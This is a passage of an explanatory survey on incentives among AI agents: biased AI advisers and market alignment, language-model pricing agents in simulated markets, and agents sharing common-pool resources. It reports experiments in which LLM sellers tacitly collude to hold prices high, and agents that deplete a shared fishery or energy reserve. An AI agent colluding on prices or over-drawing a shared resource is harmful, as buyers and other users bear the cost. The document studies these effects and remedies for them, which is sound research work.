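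The same is true of any other outcome in which she makes mistakes. Let $r$ be the probability that she prescribes the right drug and $p$ the probability that she prescribes A. Plus gets $r + 2p$ and Minus gets $r - 2p$. Either adviser can secure its payoff in the last row by revealing the result, so in a Nash equilibrium

$$r + 2p \geq 2.2 \quad \text{and} \quad r - 2p \geq -0.2.$$

Adding the two gives $2r \geq 2$, so Nora is always right. Such an equilibrium exists, because if both advisers reveal the result, neither can hide it by changing its own rule.

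Now suppose that both advisers have a bias of +2. If both say nothing, each gets 2.6, and either would drop to 2.2 by revealing the result, so silence is an equilibrium and Nora is back to 60%. Full disclosure by both is still an equilibrium, but both advisers prefer silence. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

### Market alignment

Plus and Minus are harmless together because their biases cancel. Collina and colleagues call the general condition market alignment. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility when she takes action $a$ and the true state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be adviser $i$'s utility. The advisers satisfy market alignment with error $\varepsilon$ if there are weights $w_i \geq 0$ that add up to 1 and a constant $c$ such that, for every action and state,

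$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \leq \varepsilon.$$

Plus and Minus satisfy this exactly ($\varepsilon = 0$) with equal weights. The user doesn't have to know the weights or combine the advice herself, because the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist.

According to the theorem, in every Nash equilibrium the user's expected utility is at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, minus $2\varepsilon$. The proof generalizes the argument about Nora. Suppose that one adviser switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user could ignore the others, so she would do at least as well as with an aligned adviser. In equilibrium no adviser gains by this switch. Taking the weighted average over all advisers gives

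$$E_{\text{switch}}[u] - \varepsilon \;\leq\; \sum_i w_i E_{\text{switch}}[U_i] + c \;\leq\; \sum_i w_i E_{\text{eq}}[U_i] + c \;\leq\; E_{\text{eq}}[u] + \varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use market alignment, and each lowers the guarantee by $\varepsilon$. For two advisers with the bias +2, the best constant is −1, which leaves $\varepsilon = 1$. The theorem therefore guarantees Nora 1 − 2 = −1, which is uninformative because she can't get less than 0.

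### What the guarantee requires

The middle step adds up the advisers' reasons not to switch, so it works only if the switch leads to the same decisions whichever adviser makes it. Collina and colleagues call this the identical induced distribution condition. It holds whenever an aligned adviser could tell the user enough to find her best action, for instance by passing on everything it knows. In the model, all advisers also have the same information. If only Plus could read the test, Minus would have nothing to reveal, and Nora would be right 60% of the time even though the biases cancel.

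A second theorem relaxes the condition, so that an aligned adviser need only teach the user roughly how good each action is. In return, the user must commit to reporting her honest estimates in every round and to choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{estimated utility}}$, instead of always taking the best one. Small differences in what she learns then cause only small differences in what she does, so it hardly matters who informed her. Choosing randomly lowers her expected utility by at most $\log(\text{number of actions})/\lambda$.

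The paper shows that she learns enough from honest conversation if her information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. But the explicit bound is very loose. With two actions, utilities between 0 and 1 and perfect market alignment, it guarantees a loss below a quarter only after more than $10^{22}$ rounds of conversation. Real conversations may work much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

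All these results assume that the developers take account of one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney whose utilities add up to hers. If each designs their advice as though she heard nobody else, her average utility is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. She could also get 5/3 without any advice, by always convicting. Access to advisers with opposite biases is therefore not enough by itself to give her the full-information result.

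Commitment matters just as much, because if Plus and Minus could say anything after seeing the test, Plus would always argue for A and Minus for B, and Nora would learn nothing useful from either. Collina and colleagues accept that models without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents change over time and remember past sessions. They also concede that the user in their model is unrealistically good at drawing conclusions from what she hears.

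### Experiments

The researchers tested whether a weighted mix of biased advisers can match a user better than any single adviser. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood for the user and under 100 rewordings of it that stood for the advisers. In another, the average human rating of each film stood for the user, and 100 versions of a prompt about an average moviegoer stood for the advisers. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

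With all 100 advisers, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's on the ethical scenarios and about 71% lower on the films. Results were similar for advisers with deliberately different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, and for survey data, where the researchers tried to match individual Americans' opinions with mixtures of nine language models' answers.

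This is encouraging, but the theorem requires a small error for every relevant action and state, while these tests measured the average error. A mix that matches the user on most questions could still be badly wrong about the one a developer cares about.

The researchers also computed equilibria of small games with up to six advisers, in which the user compares the advisers and then picks one. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound, as the theorem guarantees, and was usually well above it. In most cases, adding a second adviser raised her utility significantly. No language model chose a strategy in these games. In the game based on real data, the advisers were groups of film fans, and each group's average ratings served as its utilities.

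### Choosing among submitted answers

Nora can act on anything she learns, but a user who asks for a proof or a plan can only pick from what the advisers submit. This is the situation in *ALIGN*, where a principal ranks answers from several language models. Its price-of-anarchy results come from *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023), which assumes that an agent gains only if the principal picks its answer. That paper measures the principal's loss as the value to her of the best answer that any agent has, minus the value she gets in the worst equilibrium.

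Suppose one agent has answers worth 9 and 7 to the principal, and its rival's best answer is worth 6. If the agents know each other's answers, the stronger agent can win with either of its own, so it submits the one it likes better. In general, the principal gets at least the value of the runner-up's best answer. This protects her only if that answer is good. If the rival's best answer were worth 1, a stronger agent could win with an answer worth barely more than that. When values range from 0 to $L$ and the agents' skills differ enough, she can lose almost all of $L$ even in the best equilibrium.

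With $n$ equally skilled agents who know each other's answers, her expected loss is at most

$$L\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1},$$

which is half of $L$ for two agents and falls towards 37% as more join.

The principal does much worse when agents can't see each other's answers and their aims oppose hers. Each agent may then submit the answer that is worst for her, because it prefers a small chance of winning with an answer it likes to a better chance with one it dislikes. She gets only the best of these worst answers. Suppose three agents have 16 answers each, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Hajiaghayi and colleagues' formula, her loss can be at least 0.7. With 1,000 answers each, it can be at least 0.97, since agents with more answers have worse ones to submit.

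*ALIGN* therefore assumes that no agent's utility is negatively correlated with the principal's. Market alignment is a condition on the group, so it can hold even if some advisers oppose the user outright, as long as the others satisfy it on their own.

The price-of-anarchy results are theorems, and *ALIGN* doesn't measure them on language models. It does check the correlation, using small open models on mathematics problems. The average correlation was positive for every model and dataset, between 0.16 and 0.51, but for one model the correlation was positive on only 66% of grade-school problems. Overall accuracy was 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points above the best alternative method. An agent's utility in these tests was how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, so the tests provide little evidence about advisers with a commercial motive.

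### Shared training data

Collina and colleagues give a reason to expect market alignment even without rival drug companies. If every developer tries to match the user's utility but makes random errors, the errors tend to cancel as she adds advisers. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, about 500 independent advisers are enough for a 99% chance that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough, since the formula uses equal weights, but no user has close to 500 independent developers to choose from.

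Advisers trained on much the same data are also unlikely to make independent errors. Averaging can't remove an error that all advisers share, however many the user consults. The film ratings show signs of this problem, because the simple average of 100 advisers matched human ratings worse than the best single adviser did. Independent errors around the right answer should mostly have canceled. Choosing a weight for each adviser helped a lot, which suggests that the advisers still differed in useful ways.

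Market alignment can still hold despite some shared bias if at least one adviser still leans the other way. If shared data pushed both of Nora's advisers one point towards A, their biases would be +3 and −1, which weights of 1/4 and 3/4 would still cancel. If it pushed them four points, the biases would be +6 and +2. No weights could cancel those, so silence would again be an equilibrium.

### Collusion

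Plus and Minus can't make a deal that profits them both at Nora's expense, as sellers can when they agree to charge customers a high price. Their payoffs add up to $2r$, so even if they pooled them, they would want Nora to be right. Threats don't help either, because each adviser can always reveal the test result and secure the payoff it would get under full disclosure.

This depends on the biases being equal and opposite. Suppose instead that they are +5 and −2, which cancel with weights of 2/7 and 5/7. Suppose also that payoffs are in money. If Minus keeps quiet, Plus's payoff rises from 4 to 5.6 and Minus's falls from −0.2 to −1.4. Plus could therefore pay Minus any amount between 1.2 and 1.6 to keep quiet, and both would gain. Market alignment still holds perfectly, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each developer acts separately and that no money changes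 hands.

### Users who rely on one adviser

A third theorem gives the same guarantee when the user consults only one adviser, provided she first works out how well she would do with each and chooses the best. Market alignment is the only condition on the advisers. If the best offer falls short of an aligned adviser's by more than $2\varepsilon$, any rival can attract her by behaving like an aligned adviser, and at least one rival will prefer to do so.

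A user who keeps the adviser that came with her phone gets no such protection. Nora would be right 60% of the time with either Plus or Minus. If she had to choose among proposals from one agent, she could still set a minimum standard in advance. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that a well-chosen standard secures at least half the expected value of the agent's best proposal. But she has to know roughly how good the agent's proposals are likely to be. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), without this knowledge, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best proposal's value when there is only one agent.

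Nora might also benefit from other doctors' comparisons, since a developer often releases the same model to all of them. This works only if those doctors want what she wants. Collina and colleagues model a single user, and they leave open whether one set of advisers could serve many users with different aims.

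## AI agents that set prices for competing sellers

Shoppers normally benefit from competition between sellers, much as a user can benefit from rivalry between several AI advisers. A seller who charges too much loses customers. But if the sellers' agents learn to keep prices high together, this protection fails, and the buyers, who are not players in the game, pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers never communicate, and algorithmic collusion when software sets the prices.

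### A market with four sellers

Many experiments use a market that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used in 2020 to study pricing algorithms. Their version has two sellers, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extends it to four. Each seller offers a slightly different product that costs 1 to make, and all four set their prices at the same time. If seller $i$ charges $p_i$, its share of the potential buyers is

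$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}},$$

and its profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The 2 stands for the quality of the products and the 0.25 for how different they are. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing.

| All four sellers charge | Profit per seller | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (one-round Nash equilibrium) | 0.08 | 2% |
| 2.05 (best joint price for the sellers) | 0.20 | 24% |

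The second price is what a monopolist who owned all four products would choose. It is not an equilibrium of a single round, because a seller who cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08.

Suppose the sellers answer any price cut by charging 1.33 forever. By the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint pays if

$$\delta \geq \frac{0.34-0.20}{0.34-0.08} \approx 0.54.$$

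The most profitable price cut is to about 1.61, which raises the threshold to 0.56. With two sellers in the same market, the threshold would be 0.39, so collusion requires more patience when there are more sellers. Real firms are usually patient enough, because a firm that reprices every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's. The calculation shows that high prices can be stable, but agents may still not find them.

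The collusion index measures how much of the possible gain the sellers capture. If $\bar\pi$ is their average profit,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - 0.08}{0.20-0.08}.$$

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the joint-monopoly price. Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability has the same form, so agents that score well on cooperation in this market overcharge buyers. A low score is harder to interpret, because profits also fall when prices are far above the monopoly level. If all four sellers charged 3.00, most buyers would leave, each seller would earn 0.03, and the index would be about −0.4.

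### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano and co-authors simulated sellers that used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation and updates its estimates after every round. Two such sellers, with no way to communicate, learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and then both returned to the high price. This looked like the punishment that the theory of repeated games describes.

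Q-learning sellers need very long training, which limits their practical use, but language models don't. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds and told them to maximize long-run profit. According to Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the instructions mentioned neither collusion nor retaliation. Prices were much higher when the instructions told the agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability than when they pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually brings more sales. Some of the prices under the first version were above the monopoly price.

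Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that wording had the same effect, though prices were lower. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording and 29% with the second.

### Markets that mix models

In most of these experiments every seller uses the same model, but real competitors may buy from different providers. Lee tested the cheapest current model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All four got the same instruction to maximize cumulative profit, and each saw all prices and its own sales and profits for the last 20 rounds. Each model also kept short notes to itself from round to round. The models were not told the demand formula or when the game would end, and could not exchange messages.

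Lee tested eleven markets with four sellers each. In four markets, all the sellers used the same model; in six, two models ran two sellers each; and in one, every seller used a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Share of monopoly gain | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
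| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | **92%** | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers captured none of the gain because their prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20 in 14 of 20 runs, not because they competed. Both sides lose at those prices. Results for the other models also varied between runs in ways the averages don't show. Half the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled between 1.60 and 2.20.

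Mixed markets captured 31% of the gain on average and same-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. The result depended more on which models were present than on whether they differed. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both adjusted for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped. Prices in markets with Gemini fell from a higher starting point and usually settled at a higher level. GPT sellers kept making small changes, and their rivals kept responding. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

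The evidence for any single mixture is weak. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the market with one of each model differed significantly from the average of its same-model markets, and only on one of Lee's two tests. The Gemini-GPT pairing captured 5% of the gain on the first day of the experiment and 65% on the second.

### The cost of price leadership

In the markets with two models, the model that kept the price up earned less than the other. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. Under the demand formula, a seller whose price is six cents lower sells 27% more. The profit gap was about a quarter of the monopoly gain. It persisted because, after round 30, the Gemini sellers responded to only 22% of new undercuts with a price cut of their own.

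Across the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one of each model, but the figures for that market put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek. Economists described this pattern in theories of price leadership long before language models existed. The leader keeps its price high and loses sales, while followers charge slightly less and sell more. A competition authority looking for the firm that raised prices would therefore find one that gained relatively little.

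This doesn't mean a firm should avoid Gemini. Suppose two of the sellers choose their model together, knowing what the other two use. Their collusion index, calculated from their own profits, would be as follows.

| The other two use | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | **0.95** | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Claude | **0.88** | 0.79 | 0.39 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek | **0.59** | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
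| GPT | **0.52** | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.15 |

Gemini is the best reply to every model except itself, and Claude is the best reply to Gemini. The only stable combination is therefore Gemini with Claude, the most collusive market in the experiment. Some of the gaps are small for 20 runs, and these models will soon be out of date. But in the table, a firm can earn less than its rival and still earn more than it would with any other model, so firms could arrive at a collusive mix just by choosing the software that earns them the most.

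### Differences in patience and information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. Their theory starts from the patience threshold, which every seller has to meet. One impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. The others must also notice a price cut in order to punish it. If they do so with probability $\rho$, the threshold becomes

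$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_C+\rho\,(\pi_C-\pi_N)},$$

where $\pi_D$ is the profit from the cut, $\pi_C$ the profit from colluding and $\pi_N$ the competitive profit. With the numbers for the cut to 1.50, it rises from 0.54 at $\rho = 1$ to 0.70 at $\rho = 1/2$.

The experiments mostly paired two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with ten runs for each condition. Prices settled 22% above the competitive level when both sellers were instructed to value the future, at the competitive level when both were instructed to value only the current round, and 10% above it when one seller had each instruction. When both were instructed to value the future but only one could see its rival's past prices, prices settled 7% above the competitive level.

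Much of the disagreement with Lee comes from the choice of baseline. Keppo and colleagues compare the mixed pair with two patient sellers, while Lee compares each mixture with the average of the same-model markets. In the patience test, that average is 11%, almost the same as the mixed pair's 10%. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, the patient pair was 57% above the competitive price, the impatient pair 29% below it, and the mixed pair 36% above it. The patient and impatient pairs average 14% above the competitive price, so mixing raised prices by Lee's standard.

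The two studies also vary different things. Keppo and colleagues gave some sellers a shorter horizon or less data, which changes their incentives or keeps them from punishing effectively, while Lee gave every model the same goal and data. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the model, by pairing the DeepSeek model with one less than half its size, prices were 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with identical sellers, though the pair took more than twice as long to settle.

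The same paper reports that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers rises to five, but it compares prices in every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the table uses benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Average price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
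| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly, perhaps partly because it was a round number. Five sellers never agreed on a stable price, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 15% above the competitive level, compared with 3% in the paper. Adding competitors seems to weaken collusion without eliminating it.

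### Strategy or poor exploration

Some economists doubt that algorithms that set high prices are colluding. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early can keep charging a high price because it never learned that a lower one would earn more.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show how sellers who ignore their rivals' prices when they estimate demand can end up charging collusive prices. In one example, a seller's expected sales are $2.5 - p + 0.4p'$, where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is its rival's. There are no costs, the competitive price is 1.56, and the joint-monopoly price is 2.08. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, each seller's sales drop by only 0.6 for each unit increase in price, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. Each seller therefore estimates its demand as $2.5 - 0.6p$ and charges the monopoly price,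 $2.5/1.2 \approx 2.08$, without trying to cooperate with its rival or punish it.

Wu and Zeevi prove that prices approach the competitive level if both sellers keep varying their prices independently, because each seller then learns the true effect of its own price. If the sellers reduce this variation too quickly, prices settle at a level that differs from run to run. Ignoring rivals' prices is also a poor way to try to collude, because a seller who takes them into account earns more.

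Some of Lee's results fit this explanation. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned 0.03. A seller that alone cut its price to 2.05 would have earned 0.46. The agents described the price in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but no cartel that understood the market would have chosen it. Gemini and Claude sellers also rarely responded to late undercuts, so punishment alone can't explain why their prices stayed high.

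The best evidence that agents set prices strategically comes from Fish and co-authors, who reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the game again. The agent then charged significantly more, so concern about retaliation can affect prices rather than only appearing in the notes. Agents also followed their rivals' previous price changes, and did so more strongly under the instructions that led to higher prices. In Garra's replication, the response was stronger under the instructions that led to lower prices. Following a rival's price changes is therefore weak evidence of punishment, since competing sellers do it too.

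Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that whether language models keep prices high can depend on how a firm uses them. They studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and most standard learning algorithms end up pricing near cost. Language models that saw the full price history and chose a new price each round kept prices high. When models instead saw a summary of their own profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds, competition between them pushed prices down.

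Buyers pay the same whatever the cause of the high price. The cause matters more to courts, because competition law generally requires an agreement to establish illegal collusion, and to regulators choosing a remedy. A penalty can deter a seller that expects to gain by not undercutting its rivals, but a seller stuck at a price of 3.00 needs to experiment more with other prices.

### Petrol stations and human sellers

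The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied the spread of pricing software. In local markets with two firms, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. This suggests that the software affected how the firms competed, since a tool that only helped each firm estimate demand should also have helped a lone adopter. Keppo and colleagues take this result as a sign that similar algorithms may be necessary for collusion. But the study didn't test whether it mattered if the two firms used the same software, so the result is equally consistent with Lee's finding that different models can collude.

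*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens when a human replaces one of $N$ colluding AI agents in a market. In the model, products are identical and cost nothing to make, prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. The human follows a no-regret strategy, which over time does about as well as the best fixed price would have done.

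If the seller that switches had earned no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N},$$

which is 0.60 for four sellers and 0.33 for ten. A no-regret seller always gets a certain share of what buyers spend, however many rivals it has. If prices stayed high after the switch, it would earn more than it had as part of the cartel. But then the AI agents' strategies could not have been an equilibrium in the first place.

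The price can stay above zero even after a seller undercuts the others. The AI agents might all charge 1 and threaten to charge $1/N$ forever if anyone goes lower. This threat deters a calculating seller, who earns $1/N$ per round by cooperating and could earn no more than that in any round after undercutting. If a human undercuts anyway, the agents carry out the threat and the price stays near $1/N$.

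This protection depends on the AI agents not adapting to the human. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can tell who has switched and change their strategies accordingly, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. The experiments with people that they cite had mixed results. Two found that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, while another found that markets with both humans and algorithms could have lower prices than markets with humans alone.

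### Instructions, penalties and new competitors

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but tests have produced very different results. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave language models a written prohibition and found no reliable improvement. In Garra's experiment, a warning that the market was monitored reduced overpricing by more than half. Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion brought prices down to 1.04, just above cost and far below the competitive price of 1.47. Even where an instruction works, a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to include it, and regulators would struggle to check whether it had.

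Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore compared the prohibition with outside enforcement. Two firms chose how much to produce of each of two goods, and each firm had a cost advantage in one. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models in this kind of market divided it, with each firm concentrating on one good. The enforcement system used a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the rules for moving between them. One program checked the market data for signs of collusion. Another moved offenders from a warning to a fine to suspension, and back to good standing if their conduct improved. The agents received a notice of their status every round.

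Such a system deters a firm only if the chance of a sanction times its cost is at least equal to the gain from collusion. In Lee's market that gain is 0.12 per round, so a sanction with a 5% chance per round would have to cost at least 2.4, or about 12 rounds of monopoly profit.

The researchers ran each regime 90 times with pairs drawn from three models and rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Enforcement reduced the average rating from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of severe cases from 50% to 5.6%.

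These ratings measure how far the firms divided the market, not what buyers paid. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled near 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. Under the reported demand and costs, the price of each good is 63.3 in the competitive equilibrium and would be 70 if two monopolists divided the market perfectly. At 80 and 5 units the price is 57.5, which is better for buyers than competition, but the rating would still be severe because it responds to specialization. A lower rating therefore doesn't show by itself that enforcement helped buyers.

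Garra's comparison of remedies measures prices directly. For agents given the instructions that led to high prices, the table shows how far prices were from the competitive level, as a share of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

| Remedy | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the instructions | 0.24 |
| Hidden penalty on overpricing | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 |

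The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents never learned the rule and saw only their reduced profits, so the penalty influenced them only through those profits. The third seller picked random prices around the old competitive level and didn't try to undercut anyone. Each figure comes from seven runs with one model, so the ranking is tentative. A regulator can't easily create a new competitor, and in real markets it would have to estimate the competitive price before penalizing sellers for exceeding it.

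### Buyers' losses and sellers' gains

The collusion index measures only profits. Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to buyers minus what they pay. The table adds profits and consumer surplus per potential buyer in Lee's market. The first three rows are calculated from the demand formula, and the others are averages from the experiment.

| Outcome | Buyers | Sellers | Total |
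|---|---|---|---|
| Price equal to cost | 1.348 | 0 | 1.348 |
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.020 | 0.326 | 1.346 |
| Joint monopoly | 0.360 | 0.804 | 1.164 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.353 | 0.764 | 1.117 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.861 | 0.439 | 1.300 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 0.963 | 0.275 | 1.238 |
| One of each | 0.978 | 0.335 | 1.313 |
| 4 GPT | 0.290 | 0.255 | 0.545 |

When prices rise from the competitive level to the monopoly level, sellers gain 0.478 and buyers lose 0.660, or 1.38 for every 1 that sellers gain. Buyers lose more than sellers gain because some people who would have bought at the lower price no longer buy.

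If only the sellers count, the competitive equilibrium looks very inefficient, with a price of anarchy of 0.804/0.326, or about 2.5. If buyers count equally, the best possible total is 1.348 and the price of anarchy is about 1.001, so the equilibrium is almost optimal. The sellers face the same social dilemma in both cases, but society as a whole benefits when they fail to solve it.

Even when everyone counts, some comparisons depend on how buyers' gains are weighed against sellers'. Buyers do better with two GPT and two DeepSeek sellers than with four DeepSeek sellers, but the combined total for buyers and sellers is higher with four DeepSeek sellers. A utilitarian could prefer the monopoly price if money did at least 1.38 times as much good for the sellers as for the buyers, for instance if the sellers were poor farmers and the buyers a supermarket chain. The all-GPT market can't be defended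 this way, because when all four sellers charge more than 2.05, a lower common price would make both buyers and sellers better off.

When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini not to collude, it set prices close to cost, which raises the question of whether prices can be too low. In that two-seller market, moving from the competitive price to 1.04 gains buyers about 0.42 and lowers sellers' profit by about 0.40, so the total rises slightly. But sellers keep only a tenth of their competitive profit. The market model leaves out rent and wages, and a real seller who couldn't cover them would close, leaving buyers with one seller fewer.

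## AI agents that share a limited resource

When sellers' agents refrain from undercutting one another, customers pay higher prices. But a group needs such restraint when its members all draw on the same fishing ground, battery or computer network. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is gone for the others.

### A fishery with five agents

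Much of the work on language models and shared resources builds on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and co-authors published in 2024. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, and whatever remains doubles, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5, the fishery collapses permanently.

If the stock is $S$ and the total catch is $H$, next month's stock is

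$$\min\big(100,\; 2(S-H)\big).$$

A full lake therefore stays full as long as the total catch $H$ satisfies $2(100-H) \geq 100$, or $H \leq 50$, so five agents can keep taking 10 each indefinitely.

Suppose one of the five agents takes 20 units in a month while the others take 10 each. That leaves 40 units, which double to 80. To refill the lake, the agents must catch only 30 the next month instead of 50. If they share the cut equally, each gives up 4, so the greedy agent is 6 units ahead and the other four have each lost 4. Every extra unit an agent catches reduces the group's catch by 2 units a month later, but that agent loses only 0.4 units. The other agents bear the rest, which is an externality. If all five take 15 a month, they empty the lake in the second month and end up with 25 each, whereas taking 10 a month would have given them 120 each over a year.

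*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) summarizes the 2024 results. Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

That diagnosis covers only misjudgement. Even a far-sighted agent has a reason to overfish, because the others bear most of the harm. Agents that all want to save the lake can also fail if they can't agree on how much each one takes. More reasoning might correct the misjudgement but not necessarily the other two problems.

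### An energy reserve that its users ran down

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of the same model in charge of four households. Each household had 7.25 kWh of spare electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night. That left 2.75 kWh to draw from a shared reserve, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. It regrew like a fish stock, by

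$$r\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

per round, where $K$ is its capacity. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and highest, at $rK/4$, when it is half full.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, and warned it that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate and didn't know that a run had 24 rounds. In the main comparison, only the regrowth rate $r$ changed. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full, averaged over ten runs.

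| Highest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

In the last row, a small shortage led 29 of the 30 runs to empty the reserve. The group needed 11 kWh a night, but the reserve could regrow only 9.17. The households could have closed the gap by each using about 5% less.

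The researchers also calculated what four households would do if each cared only about its own supply. With a discount factor of 0.95, the households kept the reserve intact in every condition, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. With a factor of 0.90, which gives future supply less weight, they ran the reserve down almost exactly as far as Grok did. The language models behaved like impatient users, although the calculation is approximate and covers only households that follow a fixed rule throughout.

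Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and failed coordination could each produce this pattern, and that their experiment doesn't separate these causes. When they repeated the hardest condition with more reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, which suggests that it had misjudged the consequences. GPT and Grok did not improve.

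The paper calls the over-use self-defeating because the same four households later had to buy power from the grid. Within the 24 rounds these purchases were modest, averaging 17 to 40 kWh per run out of 960 kWh of night-time demand, not counting whatever the households switched off. Keeping the reserve steady would have required saving about 44 kWh. Much of the harm would come after the run ended, since an empty reserve stays empty unless someone refills it.

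### One agent that can take the rest

In Borah's experiment, one of four agents has more power than the others. The agents share a pool of up to $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to that limit. Three of them choose first and can take up to $30 each. The fourth, called the king, sees their choices and can take everything that is left. Each agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool.

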